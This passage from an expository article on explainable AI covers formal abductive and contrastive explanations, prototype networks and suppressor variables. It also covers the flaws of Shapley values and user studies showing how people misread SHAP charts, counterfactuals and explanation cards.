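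In one example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image A | Similarity, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image A scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as royal. If the network shows only the top prototype, its explanation is that the bird has a royal beak. But this is equally true of image B, which the network classifies as emperor because it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal.

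An abductive latent explanation adds prototypes until the class is certain. For image A, the next highest similarity is 3, for the neck patch, so the remaining similarities are at most 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor beak and black back have a similarity of 3 and the yellow crests have 0. Emperor would then score 81 and royal 95, so these two prototypes guarantee the class. The program can check this with simple arithmetic, without a verifier.

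Soria and colleagues computed these explanations on seven datasets. The ten most similar prototypes were usually not enough to guarantee the class. On average, it took 41 prototypes on CIFAR-10 and 239 on a dataset of 200 bird species, and the average was below ten only on MNIST. They also tried a version that uses the distances between prototypes, since a part of an image that is close to one prototype can't also be close to another that is far from the first. This version lists pairs of a prototype and an image location, and it needed 9 pairs on CIFAR-10 but more than 10,000 on the birds.

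Misclassified birds account for much of that average. Their explanations needed all 98,000 possible pairs, while those for correctly classified birds needed 671. Soria and colleagues conclude that explanations this large are arguably unreadable, and that this weakens the claim that prototype networks are interpretable by design.

The guarantee is about similarity scores, and the proof doesn't show that a prototype represents a beak. The names in the penguin example are there to make it easier to follow. In a real network, a person has to look at the training images and decide what each prototype means.

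### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Even if every AXp for a "high risk" prediction includes the patient's age, age may not affect the risk. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Age is a suppressor variable here, meaning a feature that cannot predict the disease by itself but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

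A simple version has two features and a target Y, say −1 or 1. Feature x2 is independent of Y, and x1 = Y − x2. The best model adds the two features, because x1 + x2 = Y.

For the input (−2, 3), the model correctly predicts 1. Fixing only x1 = −2 does not guarantee that prediction, because (−2, 1) gives −1, and neither does fixing only x2 = 3, because (−4, 3) gives −1. The only AXp is therefore {1,2}, which includes the uninformative feature x2. Constraints on the inputs would not remove x2, since all three inputs can occur. Haufe and colleagues report the same problem for SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations.

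Suppressor variables also complicate tests for discrimination. In this example, changing x2 alone can change the prediction, yet the model's predictions are statistically independent of x2. A hiring model could use gender in the same way, to remove gender's influence from another feature. Proving that changing gender alone can change a decision therefore does not show that the model favours one gender overall.

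One reply is that formal explanations do identify causes, but of the classifier's output. Kelly and Chockler prove this using a standard definition of an actual cause by Halpern and Pearl. Applied to a classifier, it says that a set of feature values is an actual cause of the output if:

- The input has these values and the classifier gives this output.
- Changing them would change the output for some choice of new values, with the other features held at their present values.
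- No smaller set of them meets these conditions.

These are exactly the conditions for a CXp. For (1,0,0), x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 are each an actual cause of class 0. Kelly and Chockler also prove that AXps are equivalent to causal explanations that must be sufficient in every context, where each context is an input in the feature space.

The reply is correct, but a doctor might be asking a different question. In this causal model, the features cause the classifier's output and do not affect each other. The model does not include the patient's actual disease. Predicting the effect of a treatment requires a causal model of the process that produced the data, and Haufe and colleagues point out that observations alone cannot generally determine one.

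### Comparison with importance scores

Formal explanations should also be judged against the alternatives. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates, can mislead people about which features matter. Their example has four binary features, and the class is 1 only if x1 = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1.

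For (0,0,0,0), the class is 0 and the only AXp is {2,3,4}, so x1 makes no difference when the other three features are 0. Yet x1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. As with x1 in the Boolean example, the score reflects the classifier's average output. The classifier assigns class 1 to 3 of the 16 possible inputs, but to 3 of the 8 with x1 = 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 16 decisions of each of the 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. As before, a feature is irrelevant to a decision if it is in none of that decision's AXps.

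| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks highest | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The figures for functions look worse than those for decisions because each function has 16 chances to show a problem. The worst error is rare, but in one decision out of ten, a feature that plays no part in guaranteeing the class ranks above one that does.

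An AXp explains what one particular decision depends on better than Shapley values do. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, which is too strong if the reader wants to know about the classifier's average behaviour.

The penguin network shows why it helps if a counterexample can refute an explanation. Soria and colleagues turned the reasonable-sounding royal beak explanation into a claim about every image with the same top score, and image B alone proved it false.

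### What readers add to an explanation

Even a correct explanation can mislead people if they draw conclusions it does not support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Each participant saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied.

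The participants had to answer the same four questions from each explanation, although none contained the answers to all four. They usually read the information in front of them correctly but filled the gaps with assumptions. Seven of the nine thought the features in the counterfactual were the most important to the original score. All nine judged a feature's importance from its curve, which does not show importance. Seeing the three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes, and neither did a chatbot that answered questions with a more suitable explanation.

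The researchers then tested 316 people online, using either SHAP charts or curves. Each person answered ten questions, six of which had the correct answer "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

| Help before the test | SHAP chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that says what the explanation cannot show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
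| A chatbot that also provides an explanation that can | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Nobody could use the chatbots during the test. In the SHAP groups, both chatbots also raised accuracy on questions the chart could answer, from 68% to about 80%, so people had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

Xuan and colleagues did not test abductive or contrastive explanations, but people could make similar mistakes with them. They might assume that the features outside an abductive explanation don't matter, or that any change to the features in a contrastive explanation would change the class.

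*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that the provider of an explanation should state its limits. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Even if this counterfactual is correct, it does not guarantee that a larger balance would also work, that the advice will still apply when she is two years older, or that similar applicants will get the same advice, though she may assume all of this.

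An explanation card adds this information in plain language. One card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 DM. According to the card, saving more would also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but changes such as a new job could affect the decision. A verifier can prove or refute these statements because they describe regions of the feature space. For example, Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if the new class holds throughout a box around it. The robust optimisation method of Maragno and colleagues already finds such boxes for ReLU networks.
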